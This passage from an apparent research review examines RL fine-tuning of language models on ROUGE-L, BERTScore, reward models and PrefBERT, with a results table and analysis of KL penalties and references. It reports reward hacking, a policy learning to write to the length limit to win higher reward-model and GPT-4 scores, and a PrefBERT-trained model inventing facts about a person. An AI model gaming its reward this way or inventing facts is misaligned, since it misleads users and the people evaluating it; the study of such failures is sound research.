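|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 4.7% | 194 |
| Likelihood on references | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 | 8.3% | 146 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 8.6% | 182 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 4.6% | 180 |
| Reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 4.2% | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 4.3% | 258 |

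GPT-4 rated both models' answers lower after training on ROUGE-L than with no further training. The share of the smaller model's answers rated 4 or 5 fell from 38.9% to 8.8%. In the larger model's answers, the share of repeated word pairs nearly doubled. Li and colleagues describe the ROUGE-trained answers as generic and sometimes repetitive, but the ones they print are ordinary English sentences, unlike the fragments of 2017. Repetition also rose after likelihood training, so some of it may come from imitating these references rather than from a flaw in ROUGE.

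The human ratings don't confirm the damage. People rated the larger ROUGE-trained model slightly higher than its starting point, but they didn't rate the smaller one, where GPT-4 found the biggest drop. Small differences in this column are also hard to trust, because PrefBERT's overall average is listed as 3.36, which is impossible when its average on each of the three datasets is higher.

The reward model did far more obvious harm than ROUGE did. The policy trained on it learned to write until it hit the length limit. GPT-4 gave these long answers higher scores, but people disliked them and rated them below the answers from the policy trained on ROUGE.

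Li and colleagues suspect that ROUGE-L and BERTScore gave too weak a signal, since ROUGE-L rose by only 0.05 in training. But small score differences alone can't explain weak learning under GRPO, which enlarges them by dividing by the standard deviation. A more likely problem is that small differences in ROUGE-L between long answers come largely from chance matches, and GRPO treats them as differences in quality.

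PrefBERT also has gaps. When the prompt asked for three sentences about a man called Jagadeesh Kanna, the starting model described an actor in Malayalam films, and the PrefBERT-trained model described the founder of an online furniture business. The reference answer, written by a much larger Qwen model, described an actor and director in Kannada films. At most one of these can be right. The researchers still praise the PrefBERT answer for its depth, which shows that readers can easily miss invented facts in polished prose.

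### Why the text stayed fluent

Chang and colleagues attribute BLEU's success to stronger base models, good references and better training algorithms. The KL penalty and the short training runs are other possible reasons. Experiments have tested some of these factors separately, but they rarely had people read the results.

The KL penalty has had the most direct tests. When Ramamurthy and colleagues removed it, perplexity rose, but their reward was a sentiment classifier. When Elmakies and colleagues removed it with BLEU as the reward, training diverged, but they don't describe what the model wrote. Neither test shows whether a pretrained model trained on an overlap metric would start writing fragments without the penalty.

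The evidence that the starting model matters comes mainly from the long-answer experiment, which used the same data and rewards for both model sizes. Training on ROUGE-L lowered the smaller model's GPT-4 rating by 0.59 points and the larger model's by 0.22. Training on BERTScore lowered them by 0.74 and 0.10. A stronger model seems to be harmed less by a poor reward. All the policies in these studies had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and nobody knows whether the trend continues in the much larger models of 2026. The CommonGen result also favors a better starting model, but that experiment changed the starting policy and the frozen model together, so their effects can't be separated.

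The references probably matter because an overlap reward pulls the policy toward them, which helps if they are better than what the model already writes. Chang and colleagues started from base models that followed instructions poorly, and BLEU improved them. Li and colleagues started from models that already followed instructions, and likelihood training on the references cut the ratings GPT-4 gave them to about 2.6, which suggests that GPT-4 would have rated the references poorly too. The smaller ROUGE-trained model lost the most on the Reddit questions, where the references are casual forum posts. Poor references can't be the whole explanation, though, because PrefBERT compared answers with the same references and improved both models.

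Chang and colleagues trained policies with references from five different language models. The models whose references agreed best with human preferences tended to produce better policies, but the correlation was only 0.34, and five models are far too few to establish a correlation that weak. They measured instruction following, not fluency.

Training length is the least tested explanation. The main BLEU runs on chatbot prompts made one pass through 5,000 examples, about 1,250 updates at a low learning rate. The KL penalty might not protect a longer run. Under the formula for the best policy with a KL penalty, a weight of 0.02 lets an answer one standard deviation above its group's average become $e^{50}$ times more likely relative to an average one. This is only a rough guide, because the advantages change as the policy changes, but it suggests that a penalty this weak mostly slows the policy's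 change. In Rao and colleagues' sign-language experiment, scores on automatic metrics kept rising for about 4,500 steps, but those metrics were the only measure of progress during training. The judges in the BLEU experiment read only the finished models' answers, so neither study can show whether the writing had started to get worse before training stopped.
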